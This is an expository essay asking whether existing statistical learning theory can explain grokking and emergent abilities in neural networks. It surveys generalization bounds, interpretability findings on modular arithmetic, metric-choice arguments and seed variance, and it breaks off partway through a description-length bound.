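# Can existing statistical learning theory explain sudden changes in AI performance?

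## What is the disagreement about?

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of when a model fitted to a sample will do well on new data from the same source. People who use it mostly expect gradual progress, but some neural networks do not improve that way. The best-studied case is grokking, in which test accuracy (the share of new cases that the network gets right) rises, often abruptly, long after training accuracy has become nearly perfect. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, in small networks learning arithmetic. Something similar seems to happen when a larger language model manages a task on which smaller ones failed. Researchers call these emergent abilities, though *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, warns that a metric with a threshold can create an apparent jump.

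In a short 2025 conference paper, *Reconciling Grokking with Statistical Learning Theory*, Oneto, Ridella and colleagues concluded that "existing theories are sufficient" to explain grokking, one such sudden change, and that no new framework is needed. Oneto, Ridella and Anguita had made a similar argument in *Do we really need a new theory to understand over-parameterization?* (2023), where they argued that known theories help explain models that keep improving as they grow past the number of parameters needed to fit their data.

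Wang (2026), by contrast, argues in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* that standard learning theory does not predict that a network that already fits its training data perfectly will later improve on test data, or that the improvement will be abrupt. Wang's main experiment tests only the abruptness, because the network is trained and evaluated on the same four input patterns. For the delay, Wang relies on a companion study with a separate test set. Hu (2024), in *Toward Demystifying Grokking*, likewise introduces this behavior, known as grokking, as one of the surprises that "defy classical theory". Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, thinks decades-old theory covers most of the supposedly strange behavior of deep networks, and leaves grokking aside on the ground that people do not typically regard it as inconsistent with that theory.

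Much of the apparent conflict between these positions comes from two vague words, "explain" and "existing". Distinguishing their possible meanings requires some terminology.

### Training, testing and the gap between them

A learning algorithm takes training data, which are examples of inputs paired with their correct outputs, and returns a function that maps inputs to outputs. Test data are examples from the same source that the algorithm has not used. A loss function scores each prediction, with higher scores for worse predictions. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Its average is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the error rate.

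Training usually minimizes a smoother loss than the number of mistakes, since that number does not change when the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) change slightly. Accuracy can therefore change without a similar change in the loss. In *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization*, Amir (2026) constructs a family of training processes in which test accuracy rises from zero to one within an ever shorter interval, while the squared loss on new data hardly changes over that interval.

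Theorists want to know a model's expected loss on a new example. Nobody can compute it exactly, because nobody knows the distribution that the examples come from, so in practice they estimate it from test data. The generalization gap is the difference between a model's error on new data and its error on the training data. Suppose a network answers every training example correctly but only 5% of the test examples. Its gap is 95 percentage points. If it later answers 99% of the test examples correctly, the gap has shrunk to one point while the training error has stayed at zero. The improvement in grokking is therefore almost entirely a fall in the generalization gap. Statistical learning theory studies this gap, so it is fair to expect the theory to have some bearing on grokking. The case is also awkward, because the change does not show in the training loss. Bertolotti and Cazzola ask in *A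 Survey on Grokking* what drives generalization if the training loss does not.

Networks learn by gradient descent. At each step the algorithm works out in which direction the training loss L falls fastest and moves the weights θ a small distance that way:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where η is the step size. Many training runs add weight decay, a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² on the size of the weights. The step then becomes

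θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − η∇L(θ)

so that every step also shrinks all weights by a small fixed fraction. Once the network fits its training data, the gradient of the loss is close to zero and the shrinkage is most of what remains. The weights go on moving, slowly, among solutions that fit the training data about equally well. Some of those solutions may do far better on new data than others.

Amir defines grokking formally, without assuming a cause. The memorization time is the first moment at which the training loss falls to some small value. The grokking time is the first moment from then on at which test accuracy reaches a chosen high level. Delayed grokking occurs if the grokking time is finite and substantially larger than the memorization time. The definition does not specify how much larger, and it does not require test accuracy to rise quickly. The delay and the abruptness are therefore separate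 facts to explain, and a theory may explain only one of them.

### The general form of a bound

The main products of statistical learning theory are generalization bounds, which are proven upper limits on the error on new data. Most of them share one shape. With probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the training data,

error on new data ≤ training error + complexity term + confidence term

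The complexity term grows when the algorithm or the model can memorize more. The confidence term accounts for the risk of an unrepresentative sample. It grows when there are fewer examples or when δ is smaller, which means requiring more certainty.

Wilson works with an especially simple case, in which complexity is the number of bits C needed to store the trained model. For an error rate, the complexity and confidence terms then combine under one square root:

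√[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

where n is the number of training examples. Take 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05. A model that compresses to 1,000 bits gets a limit of about 0.19 above its training error, so if it makes no mistakes in training, it will (with 95% confidence) be wrong on at most 19% of new cases. A model that needs 100,000 bits gets a limit of about 1.86. No error rate can exceed 1, so this second bound excludes nothing, and theorists call such a bound vacuous. The model might still be excellent on new data.

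The inequality has no term for training time and concerns only the model that the algorithm returned. One can recompute the right-hand side after every thousand steps and plot it, but the theorem does not determine the shape of the resulting curve.

### Four things that "explains" can mean

In the least demanding sense, a theory explains a jump if the jump doesn't contradict it. This is the sense in which Wilson can set grokking aside. A bound that is vacuous during the plateau (the stretch of training in which measured performance hardly changes) permits poor test accuracy, and a tight bound after the jump agrees with good test accuracy. This kind of compatibility is easy to achieve, since the same bound would also have permitted a run with no jump, but it is not automatic. According to a common rule of thumb from the theory, the complexity term grows in proportion to the number of gradient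 steps, which suggests that very long training should do harm. Grokking conflicts with that rule, and Oneto and colleagues answer that the rule is an oversimplification and was never the theory's final position.

A more ambitious kind of explanation is tracking, in which some quantity that the theory defines changes along with the jump. Oneto and colleagues offer this kind of explanation using hypothesis stability, which is how little, on average, a trained model's loss changes when one removes or replaces a single training example. They measured it, or a computable stand-in for it, during training, and they report that the model becomes less sensitive to single examples even while its training curve is flat. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) uses "explain" in a closely related sense, in which a bound explains generalization by coming close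 to the true error.

Tracking the measured error counts in a theory's favor, because some theories fail to do it. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) points to published bounds that rise as the training set grows, while the measured error falls. It also lists seven requirements for a good theory of generalization error. Four require the predicted error to move with the true error when one changes the difficulty of the data, the size of the training set, the architecture or the optimization method. The other three require the prediction to be reasonably close to the truth, efficient to compute and rigorous. The list doesn't include the number of training steps, which is the variable that matters in grokking. Even perfect tracking would leave open whether the tracked quantity causes the jump or merely accompanies it.

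Prediction is a stricter standard, because the theory must determine before training starts whether a jump will happen and when. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) does this for a deliberately simple model. Each input contains one weak feature of size ε that determines the correct label exactly, together with many features of pure noise. The model quickly fits most of its training labels using accidental patterns in the noise, but takes much longer, on the order of 1/ε, to learn the real feature. The paper's formulas use ε, the weight decay, the starting weights, the number of examples and the number of noise features to predict one of three outcomes: early generalization, late generalization at a calculable time, or failure to reach the target accuracy. For instance, with 400 examples, 360 noise features and ε = 0.01, the formulas predict that a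 weight decay of 0.001 would be too strong for test accuracy ever to reach 95%, and in the paper's simulation it never did.

Amir proves that the training process alone is not, in general, enough to infer whether or when a model will generalize, because the same training run can generalize to one population of test cases and fail on another. Predicting the jump therefore also requires some knowledge of the task.

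In the most demanding sense, explaining a jump means proving from the task, the model and the training method that the jump, or at least the delay, will occur. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, give such a proof for ridge regression, which is ordinary linear regression with weight decay. They prove that, given enough examples, enough features and a random starting point, the training error becomes small early, while the test error stays above a fixed level long afterwards and then eventually becomes arbitrarily small. Their lower bound on the delay grows without limit as the weight decay shrinks. They use a classical generalization bound in the final stage of the proof and analyze gradient descent in the earlier stages, so the old theory supplies part of the derivation. The proof covers only a linear model, but Xu and colleagues also found in experiments that the delay in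 small nonlinear networks depends on the training settings in qualitatively the same way.

Much of the literature that calls grokking unexplained uses "explain" to mean "predict" or "derive." *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), for example, starts from the premise that we don't yet know why grokking takes so long. Even clear evidence that stability improves during the plateau would not answer that question.

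### Which theory counts as existing

"Existing theory" can also be read broadly or narrowly. In the narrowest sense, it means only generalization bounds. Oneto, Ridella and colleagues (2026) sort these bounds into six families in *Reconciling grokking with statistical learning theory*, the journal article that followed the conference paper. The families differ in whether the proof relies on the richness of the available functions, compression of the data, stability, randomized predictors (the PAC-Bayes family), differential privacy or information theory.

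Even people who accept this reading disagree about which bounds explain the behavior of deep networks. Wilson credits PAC-Bayes bounds and bit-counting bounds of the kind shown above. He denies that VC dimension or Rademacher complexity, which measure how flexible a whole class of functions is, can explain it. Valle-Pérez and Louis say it is widely acknowledged that classical worst-case analyses are not enough. So "classical theory fails" and "old theory suffices" can both be true, because they can refer to different theorems from roughly the same decades.

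A wider reading of "statistical learning theory" includes computational learning theory, the study of how much computation a learner needs. This reading has some historical basis. Valle-Pérez and Louis note that Leslie Valiant's 1984 framework, from which much of the modern theory descends, required the learning algorithm to be computationally efficient, and that later usage dropped this condition.

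What counts as "existing theory" also matters in practice, as sparse parity, a task on which small networks grok, illustrates. Every input is a string of +1s and −1s, and the label is the product of the values at a few unknown positions. With 40 positions, three of which matter, there are 9,880 candidate triples. Any wrong triple disagrees with the right one on half of all inputs, so a few dozen random examples will almost always single out the right one. The problem therefore requires little data, and a bound based on the number of candidates reflects this. The computation needed to find the triple, however, depends on the search method. Existing theory can help explain the length of a plateau if it includes results about that computation, but it explains very little if it consists of bounds alone.

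The widest reading of "statistical learning theory" includes the statistical mechanics of learning, which physicists developed around 1990. They treated a learning machine as a system with a very large number of interacting parts and calculated its typical error rather than an upper bound on it. For some perceptrons, which are simple one-layer classifiers, they found that test error drops discontinuously at a critical number of examples. In *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, Žunkovič and Ilievski connect their own solvable models of grokking to what they call "standard (perceptron) statistical learning theory", which suggests that they count perceptron theory as part of statistical learning theory. Anyone who counts the physicists' work as existing theory can fairly say that sudden generalization is an old result. The match with grokking is imperfect,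 because the drop in the earlier work occurs as the number of examples increases, while grokking happens over training time with the examples held fixed.

### Different words, same facts

Wang disagrees with Oneto and colleagues, but little of the disagreement is about facts. Oneto and colleagues claimed in their conference paper that existing theory is sufficient, while Wang wrote that standard theory does not predict the jump. In their 2026 journal article, Oneto and colleagues still maintain that grokking requires no departure from existing theory, although the abstract now offers "insights" and no longer claims sufficiency. They also state what the theory lacks. Norm-based bounds, which compute complexity from the size of the weights, assume a fixed model, so a theoretical account of how these bounds evolve over training lies outside their scope. Oneto and colleagues consider a theoretical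 link between these bounds and grokking "likely difficult, or even impossible", because grokking depends on the dataset and the complexity term does not explicitly do so. For stability, they write that an analysis of the trend over training is "beyond the present capabilities" of the bounds.

Wang could accept all of these statements, since they imply that the bounds do not predict the late improvement or its timing, which is Wang's complaint. Oneto and colleagues claim that existing theory, read narrowly, tracks the improvement, while Wang denies that "standard learning theory", a term left undefined, predicts it. Both claims can be true. They could still have a factual disagreement about whether the tracking is reliable, that is, whether stability improves before the jump in most networks that grok and stays unchanged in those that never grok.

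## Which sudden changes have been observed, and which survive a change of metric?

Performance can jump as different quantities increase. In grokking, it jumps as a single network is trained for longer. In the literature on emergent abilities, it jumps as model size or training compute increases, and each point on the curve is a different network. In the physicists' results on perceptrons, it jumps as the number of training examples increases.

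A theory that explains one kind of jump may not explain the others. To explain a jump over training time, a theory has to describe how the weights change after the network has fitted its training data. A jump over model size appears when we compare fully trained networks, and it could occur even if each network had learned at a steady pace. The choice of metric also matters, because some scores rise steeply while the underlying skill improves slowly.

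### Jumps over training time

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) to fill in incomplete arithmetic tables. Their best-known example is division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 96 and x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn how the numbers relate only from the entries it was given. The full table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, and they trained the network on a random half.

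Training accuracy was close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out half of the table barely improved until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near a million. The delay is clear, but it is less clear that the rise was abrupt, because the published curve has a logarithmic time axis, which gives the steps from 100,000 to a million the same width as those from 100 to 1,000. On a linear axis, the rise may take up most of the run.

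Power and colleagues chose the settings of that run to emphasize how late generalization can begin. They found that grokking was typical only when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalize within the allotted steps. With more data, the training and test curves stayed closer together. On a different task, composing permutations of five objects, they measured how long networks took to reach 99% accuracy on unseen entries. When the training set was around 25 to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the table from it increased the median time by 40 to 50%, so removing five points would multiply the time by between five and eight. The time needed to fit the training data hardly changed. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, one of the more complicated formulas, the networks never generalized within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95% of the table.

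Accuracy can jump while the loss barely changes, as in Amir's construction. In the division run, however, the loss on unseen entries rose between about step 100 and about step 100,000, and only then began to fall. So the loss was not steadily improving while accuracy stayed flat.

A rising loss still doesn't prove that the network was making no progress. The usual loss for such networks is cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the right answer. This loss rises when the network becomes more confident in its wrong answers, even if a useful mechanism is forming in its weights.

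Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found such a mechanism. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It fitted those sums quickly and generalized to the rest after around 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the finished network calculates. It converts each number into an angle, so that adding numbers becomes adding rotations, and the total wraps around at 113 as a clock face does at 12. To choose an answer for a + b, it gives every candidate c a score made of waves of the form

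cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Each wave peaks when c is the right answer. The network used five frequencies k, and their waves reinforce one another at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere. Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by deleting parts of the network's output. Deleting any one of the five frequencies raised the loss significantly, while deleting everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%.

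Once they knew the five frequencies, they looked for them throughout the training run. They computed a restricted loss, using only those frequencies, and an excluded loss, measured on the training examples with those frequencies removed. For the first 1,400 epochs the network only memorized. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat, but the restricted loss began to fall and the excluded loss rose, so the network was coming to rely on the calculation even for examples it had already memorized. The test loss dropped suddenly only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, while weight decay was removing what remained of the memorized solution.

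Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking is a gradual process "rather than being a sudden shift". That describes the mechanism fairly, but test loss still drops suddenly. A theory therefore has to explain both why the calculating mechanism grows and why its growth improves performance on unseen sums so little until the memorized solution goes away.

The restricted loss can't give advance warning, because computing it requires knowing the finished network's frequencies. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict when the transition will happen. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, reports that nearly all other demonstrations linking internal changes to changes in behavior are also retrospective.

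The two experiments also gave different results on weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without it or some other form of regularization, whereas Power and colleagues' division run grokked with none. One possible reason is that Power and colleagues computed most of their updates from random batches of examples, which adds noise, while Nanda and colleagues used all the training data at every step. Power and colleagues found that adding some noise helped generalization.

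Language models can also improve suddenly during training without a long period of perfect training accuracy beforehand. Barez and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues of induction heads, which are components that look for an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict whatever followed it. After seeing A B C A B, a model with induction heads predicts C. In the models studied, these components formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training (a token is a word or a piece of one). The models' ability to use earlier text improved sharply in the same window, and the training loss showed a small bump. Olsson and colleagues then altered the architecture so that a single layer could do what normally takes two. With this change, one-layer models acquired the ability, which they otherwise never do, and deeper models made the transition earlier. This intervention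 is better evidence of a cause than the matching timing alone.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) likewise reports abrupt, simultaneous changes in several measures, including word length and vocabulary, during the training of a small language model. A scoring threshold can't produce these changes because the measures are continuous.

### Jumps with model size

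The standard reference for jumps with model size is *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). The paper plots scores against the amount of computation used in training, and counts an ability as emergent if performance stays close to random guessing up to some scale and then rises well above random. It sets no numerical cut-off for "well above".

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" includes three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication among its examples. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on these problems until the version with 13 billion parameters, or weights, and Google's LaMDA models until the version with 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did substantially better.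 On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model failed when given one worked example, and its developers suggested that its architecture might be the reason. Google's PaLM later succeeded at 540 billion parameters without the architectural change they had proposed.

In the addition example, the threshold differs fivefold between two model families, so it isn't a fixed property of the task. Wei and colleagues also say this, and they expect better training data to lower the threshold.

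These curves also have few points. PaLM came in versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, so each model is about eight times as large as the one before. A score that rises smoothly over an eightfold increase in size will look like a jump from one model to the next. In a later blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei grants that a finer series of sizes might show a smooth rise, but argues that the flat part would remain and that nobody could predict the rise by extrapolating from the flat part.

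### How a score can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from the choice of score. Suppose an answer is 30 tokens long and earns one point if all 30 are right and zero otherwise. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it earns the point with probability p³⁰.

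| Chance that each token is right | Expected number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 6 | 0.001 |
| 0.90 | 3 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 0.21 |
| 0.97 | 0.9 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 0.74 |

When the model's accuracy on each token rises slightly, from 0.90 to 0.99, its score goes from near failure to a comfortable pass. The average number of wrong tokens declines steadily over the same range, from 3 to 0.3.

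Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to model size through scaling laws, the empirical finding that a language model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows. Suppose that the cross-entropy per token is (N/c)^(−a), where N is the number of parameters and a and c are positive constants. The chance of a right token is then exp(−(N/c)^(−a)), and the chance that an answer of m tokens is entirely right is about

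exp(−m(N/c)^(−a))

This is only an approximation, because errors in different tokens are not independent. Schaeffer and colleagues concede this but say the approximation still reproduces the shape of the published curves.

On a logarithmic size axis, a longer answer shifts this curve toward larger models without making it steeper, because multiplying m by 30 has the same effect as multiplying c by 30^(1/a). If a were 0.5, the curve for 30-token answers would be the single-token curve moved to models 900 times as large. The climb from 0.04 to 0.74 would take a 110-fold increase in size, but that is little more than two steps in a family whose models grow eightfold at a time. Whether an ability seems to appear suddenly therefore depends on the score, the spacing of the models, and which part of the curve the available models cover.

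A short test can also make an ability look absent on a plot. In the top row of the table, the model would answer about one question in 800 correctly, so it would most likely score zero on a test of 100 questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact scoring, the ability seemed to appear suddenly for answers of four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by the number of edits needed to correct them, performance improved smoothly with model size. After generating more test questions, they found that every model, including the smallest, was above chance even under exact scoring.

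"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" uses published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, because most of the other models could not be queried. Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed any sign of emergence. Two metrics, multiple-choice accuracy and exact match, accounted for over 92% of the abilities that earlier researchers had labeled emergent. The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics, since the most widely used metrics would account for most of the cases even if the choice of metric had no effect.

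Their test on LaMDA is more direct. They rescored tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy had jumped, using the Brier score instead, and the jumps disappeared. For a question with two options, the Brier score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability placed on the right option. They also deliberately produced new "emergent abilities" in image-processing networks that nobody had thought of as emergent, by choosing a suitable metric.

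Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. For six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the cross-entropy on the right answers improved with model size, even among small models whose scores were still flat.

### What the metric argument leaves standing

One reply is that an all-or-nothing score is often the right one. As Wei points out, anyone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary and unhelpful. Boaz Barak gives a related example in Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*, that of an athlete learning to clear a one-meter hurdle. The height of her jump increases gradually, while her chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Barak accepts that many abrupt curves are of this kind but denies that this makes them a mirage. A long chain of reasoning fails if one step is wrong, so the steep curve reflects a real change in which problems the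 model can solve.

This reply is correct about usefulness, but it does not rebut the point that matters most for a theory of learning. If multiplication turns a smooth loss into a steep score, the theory only has to explain the smooth loss.

Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that Schaeffer and colleagues don't explain how to predict which metric will improve abruptly, or when. Their formula could in principle make these predictions, since a and c determine where the rise occurs and one could estimate both from small models. Wei had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could predict exact scores from smooth ones in this way. Barak suspects that we may not know how to break a hard task into simple steps until some model has solved it, in which case there is no per-step accuracy to extrapolate.

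A different method has since improved prediction somewhat, though it doesn't explain why the threshold for an ability exists. According to Barez and colleagues' summary, Snell and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on the task in question, which makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. They used how far the threshold moved with the amount of extra training to predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation.

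The most damaging reply, if it holds up, is that some jumps remain under a continuous metric. Wei's example is converting text from the phonetic alphabet, where the cross-entropy itself has a large kink. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a broader case. It plots models' results on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese, against their loss on general training text rather than their size. Accuracy, the probability of the right choice and the Brier score all stay flat until that loss falls to a certain level, and then improve. Before that level, the Brier score is no better than guessing.

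This conflicts with what the LaMDA result suggests, although the tasks and models differ. The unusual horizontal axis can't have caused the flat part. Changing the axis can stretch or compress a rise, but models that all perform at chance form a flat line on any axis.

Wei also mentions tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes before it rises sharply. A metric that only exaggerates a steady improvement could not produce that decline.

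The metric argument applies much less to grokking on modular arithmetic than to emergent abilities. The answer is a single symbol, so getting it right doesn't require a long string of correct symbols. The test loss also shows the delay in generalization, and in Nanda and colleagues' run it shows the sudden drop too.

### One training run per model size

Another weakness of nearly all plots of emergent abilities is that each point comes from one training run. A number called the seed determines the random starting weights and, usually, the random order of the training examples. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add long numbers, with 200 seeds at each model size. The training examples had up to 35 digits and the test examples had 40. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that could handle the longer numbers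 and one that could not, with few runs in between.

Such clustering can make a gradual change look like a jump. Suppose that 20% of runs succeed at one size, 50% at the next and 80% at the one after. A researcher who trains one model at each size will see a sudden jump at a size that depends on luck. On a related counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that some seeds produced a sharp jump with increasing size while others produced a nearly straight line, with the same data and training settings. On the addition task, the most common result switched from failure to success at a certain size, while the average over all seeds and the share of successful runs changed more gradually.

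One change was abrupt even across the whole population of runs. No run with fewer than three layers succeeded, but at three layers a cluster of successful runs appeared. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity that the task requires. Most runs succeeded only at much larger sizes, so a plot with one run per size would probably have put the threshold too high.

They also checked whether the clusters came from scoring answers as right or wrong. They replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token of the answer, and the two clusters remained. This counts against the strongest form of the metric argument, because a continuous score should have merged the clusters if the threshold had created them.

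Zhao and colleagues ran a more realistic test on Qwen2.5, an existing family of language models, because training hundreds of large models from scratch would cost too much. They reset the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 random restarts for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero. At 10%, the runs split into two groups, one near zero and one at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, every run scored around or above 25%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached that level consistently with the 10% mixture.

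A score near zero on a four-option exam is worse than guessing, so the model was not giving answers in the required format. The runs differed mostly in whether they gained that format, though some in the upper group also recovered part of the knowledge that the exam tests. Here too, the runs still formed two groups when measured by loss on the MMLU questions, but their losses on the training text formed a single smooth cluster.

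Random variation may also explain some of Wei's declining curves. On the counting task, average accuracy fell over part of the size range because fewer runs succeeded there, even though the average among successful runs kept rising.

Zhao and colleagues have weaker support for their claim, citing Schaeffer and colleagues, that 8% of the sharpest BIG-Bench jumps survive a better metric. Schaeffer and colleagues report that 92% of the abilities earlier researchers had found appeared under two particular metrics. The other 8% appeared under different metrics, some of which also have thresholds.

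The effect of the random seed seems to depend on the task. Nanda and colleagues trained five networks on modular addition with different seeds, and all five grokked. In repeated language-model training runs by van der Wal and colleagues (2025, cited by Barez and colleagues), abilities generally appeared at similar stages, although a few runs differed substantially. When runs split into two clusters, a theory has to give the probability of success at each size, and a single curve can't confirm or refute it.

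### The benchmarks of 2026

Recent public benchmarks seem to show both smooth and abrupt improvement. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimated that the best score had grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024, and a later Epoch analysis with data up to September 2026 put the growth at about 14 points a year. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best model scored 0.50% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for that model in September.

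The two trends are compatible because an average over many tasks can climb steadily while individual tasks jump at different times. The ARC-AGI-3 figures also depend heavily on the test conditions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the environments. On the same day, it scored 99.9% on another harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context.

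Neither trend can test a theory of jumps. Both plot record scores by date, and the developer, architecture, training data, training method and amount of computation spent on each answer may change from one record to the next. Companies publish little about these changes. The theories in dispute are about what happens when one of these factors varies and the others stay fixed, as in Power and colleagues' runs with different shares of the table or Zhao and colleagues' runs with different numbers of layers. Nobody outside OpenAI can train GPT-6 Astra again at half the size, or with 200 seeds. A jump between two releases could come from a threshold in scale or from a better training recipe, and the plotted scores would look the same.

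## What can a generalization bound say about a sudden change?

The training examples, architecture and training method don't change during a grokking run. A generalization bound can therefore change only if its complexity term depends on the network's current weights or on the number of steps taken, and some of the best-known complexity terms depend on neither.

### Everything the architecture could compute

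The Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, measures how flexible an architecture is on tasks with two labels. It is the largest number d such that, for some set of d inputs, suitable weights can produce all 2^d possible labelings. With n training examples, the limit on the generalization gap is of order √(d/n), up to a logarithmic factor. For networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, d can be roughly as large as the number of weights times the number of layers (reviewed in Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, 2021, *Deep learning*). The bound is vacuous for a ReLU network with more weights than training examples.

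A smaller d would not help explain grokking, because d is a property of the architecture and has the same value when the network has only memorized its examples as when it has generalized. It also depends on details that hardly matter in practice. In an example from Bartlett and colleagues, adding a tiny ripple to the ReLU function raises the VC dimension of a network with one adjustable weight from a small constant to infinity.

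Rademacher complexity takes the actual inputs into account. Replace the labels of the n training inputs with coin flips, +1 or −1, and look for the function in the class that agrees with them best. Rademacher complexity is the agreement to expect on average:

R = E max_f |(1/n) Σ ε_i f(x_i)|

where the ε_i are the coin flips and f ranges over the class. If the architecture can fit any labeling of the inputs, R equals 1 and the bound excludes nothing. A network that groks starts by memorizing, so it probably has that capacity. And R, like d, stays put during training if the class contains everything the architecture can compute.

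### Restricting the class by the size of the weights

Theorists can get a moving bound by applying Rademacher complexity to a smaller class, namely all networks whose weights are no larger than some size B. Bartlett and colleagues give a simple case. Take a two-layer network with d inputs between −1 and 1 and smooth hidden units whose output stays between −1 and 1. Suppose the sizes of the weights entering each hidden unit sum to at most B, and those of the output weights to at most 1. Then

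R ≤ B √(2 ln(2d) / n)

A yes-or-no question about two numbers modulo 97 has 194 inputs if each number is coded as 97 zeros and ones. With 4,704 training examples, R is at most about 0.05B. The bound on the error rate adds 4R to the training loss, so it is vacuous unless B is below about 5. A hidden unit whose 194 incoming weights have an average size of 0.1 has a B of 19.4, which makes the 4R term 3.9.

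Such a term can fall while the training error stays at zero, since weight decay keeps shrinking the weights. In deeper networks it can fall fast. For L layers whose weights each have norm at most B, one of the bounds grows like B^L, so halving all the weights of a three-layer network divides the term by eight. (Strictly, a theorist must choose B before seeing the data. The usual remedy is to prove the bound for a series of values, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, and then use the smallest one that covers the trained network, which costs a slightly larger confidence term.)

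Bartlett and colleagues also describe a case in which this classical approach fully succeeds. If the labels contain no errors and some network of complexity r answers every possible input correctly, then the least complex network that fits the training data has complexity r or less. That network's error on new data must approach zero as the training set grows. Modular arithmetic has no errors in its labels, so the result covers a network that has reached the simplest solution. A network on the plateau has found a different solution that also fits the data. The theorem doesn't determine how long gradient descent takes to get from that solution to the simplest one, or whether it ever does.

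### Sensitivity to one example

Hypothesis stability belongs to the learning algorithm and the data source together. Train on a dataset D and record the loss on one of its examples, z. Then replace z with a fresh example, train again from the start, and record the new model's loss on the old z. Oneto, Ridella and Anguita, in *Do We Really Need a New Theory to Understand the Double-Descent?* (2022), define the complexity term as the average difference:

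H = E |loss of A(D) on z − loss of A(D′) on z|

where D′ is the altered dataset and A(D) is the model that the algorithm produces from D. Training for 1,000 steps and training for 100,000 steps count as two different algorithms, so H can change over a run.

The definition becomes much simpler for a network that fits its training data perfectly. The loss of A(D) on z is zero because z was in the training set. A(D′) never trained on z, so its average loss there is the expected loss on new data. So after memorization, H equals the expected loss on new data, averaged over possible training sets. If a network groks, H has to fall with the test loss, as long as both are measured with the same loss function. Finding that the two move together is therefore weak evidence that stability explains the improvement.

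This also helps explain why Bartlett and colleagues write that stability methods "appear to be inapplicable" to models that fit their training data perfectly, while Oneto and colleagues apply them to exactly those models. One can estimate H for such a model, but to prove in advance that H is small, one would have to prove that the error on new data is small, which was the original problem. Faulty labels can even prevent H from being small. If 10% of the labels in a two-label task are wrong at random, H cannot fall below 0.1 however much data there is, because no model can tell from the other examples whether the label of z is wrong. Modular arithmetic at least avoids this second problem.

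### The length of a description

Description-length bounds rest on a short proof, which Wilson reproduces. Before seeing any data, give every possible model h a weight P(h), with all the weights adding up to at most 1. For a single model chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality states that its error on new data exceeds its training error by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²). Choose t separately for each model, so that this probability equals P(h)δ. The chance that any model at all breaks its limit is then at most the sum of these probabilities, which is δ. Solving for t gives, for an error rate,

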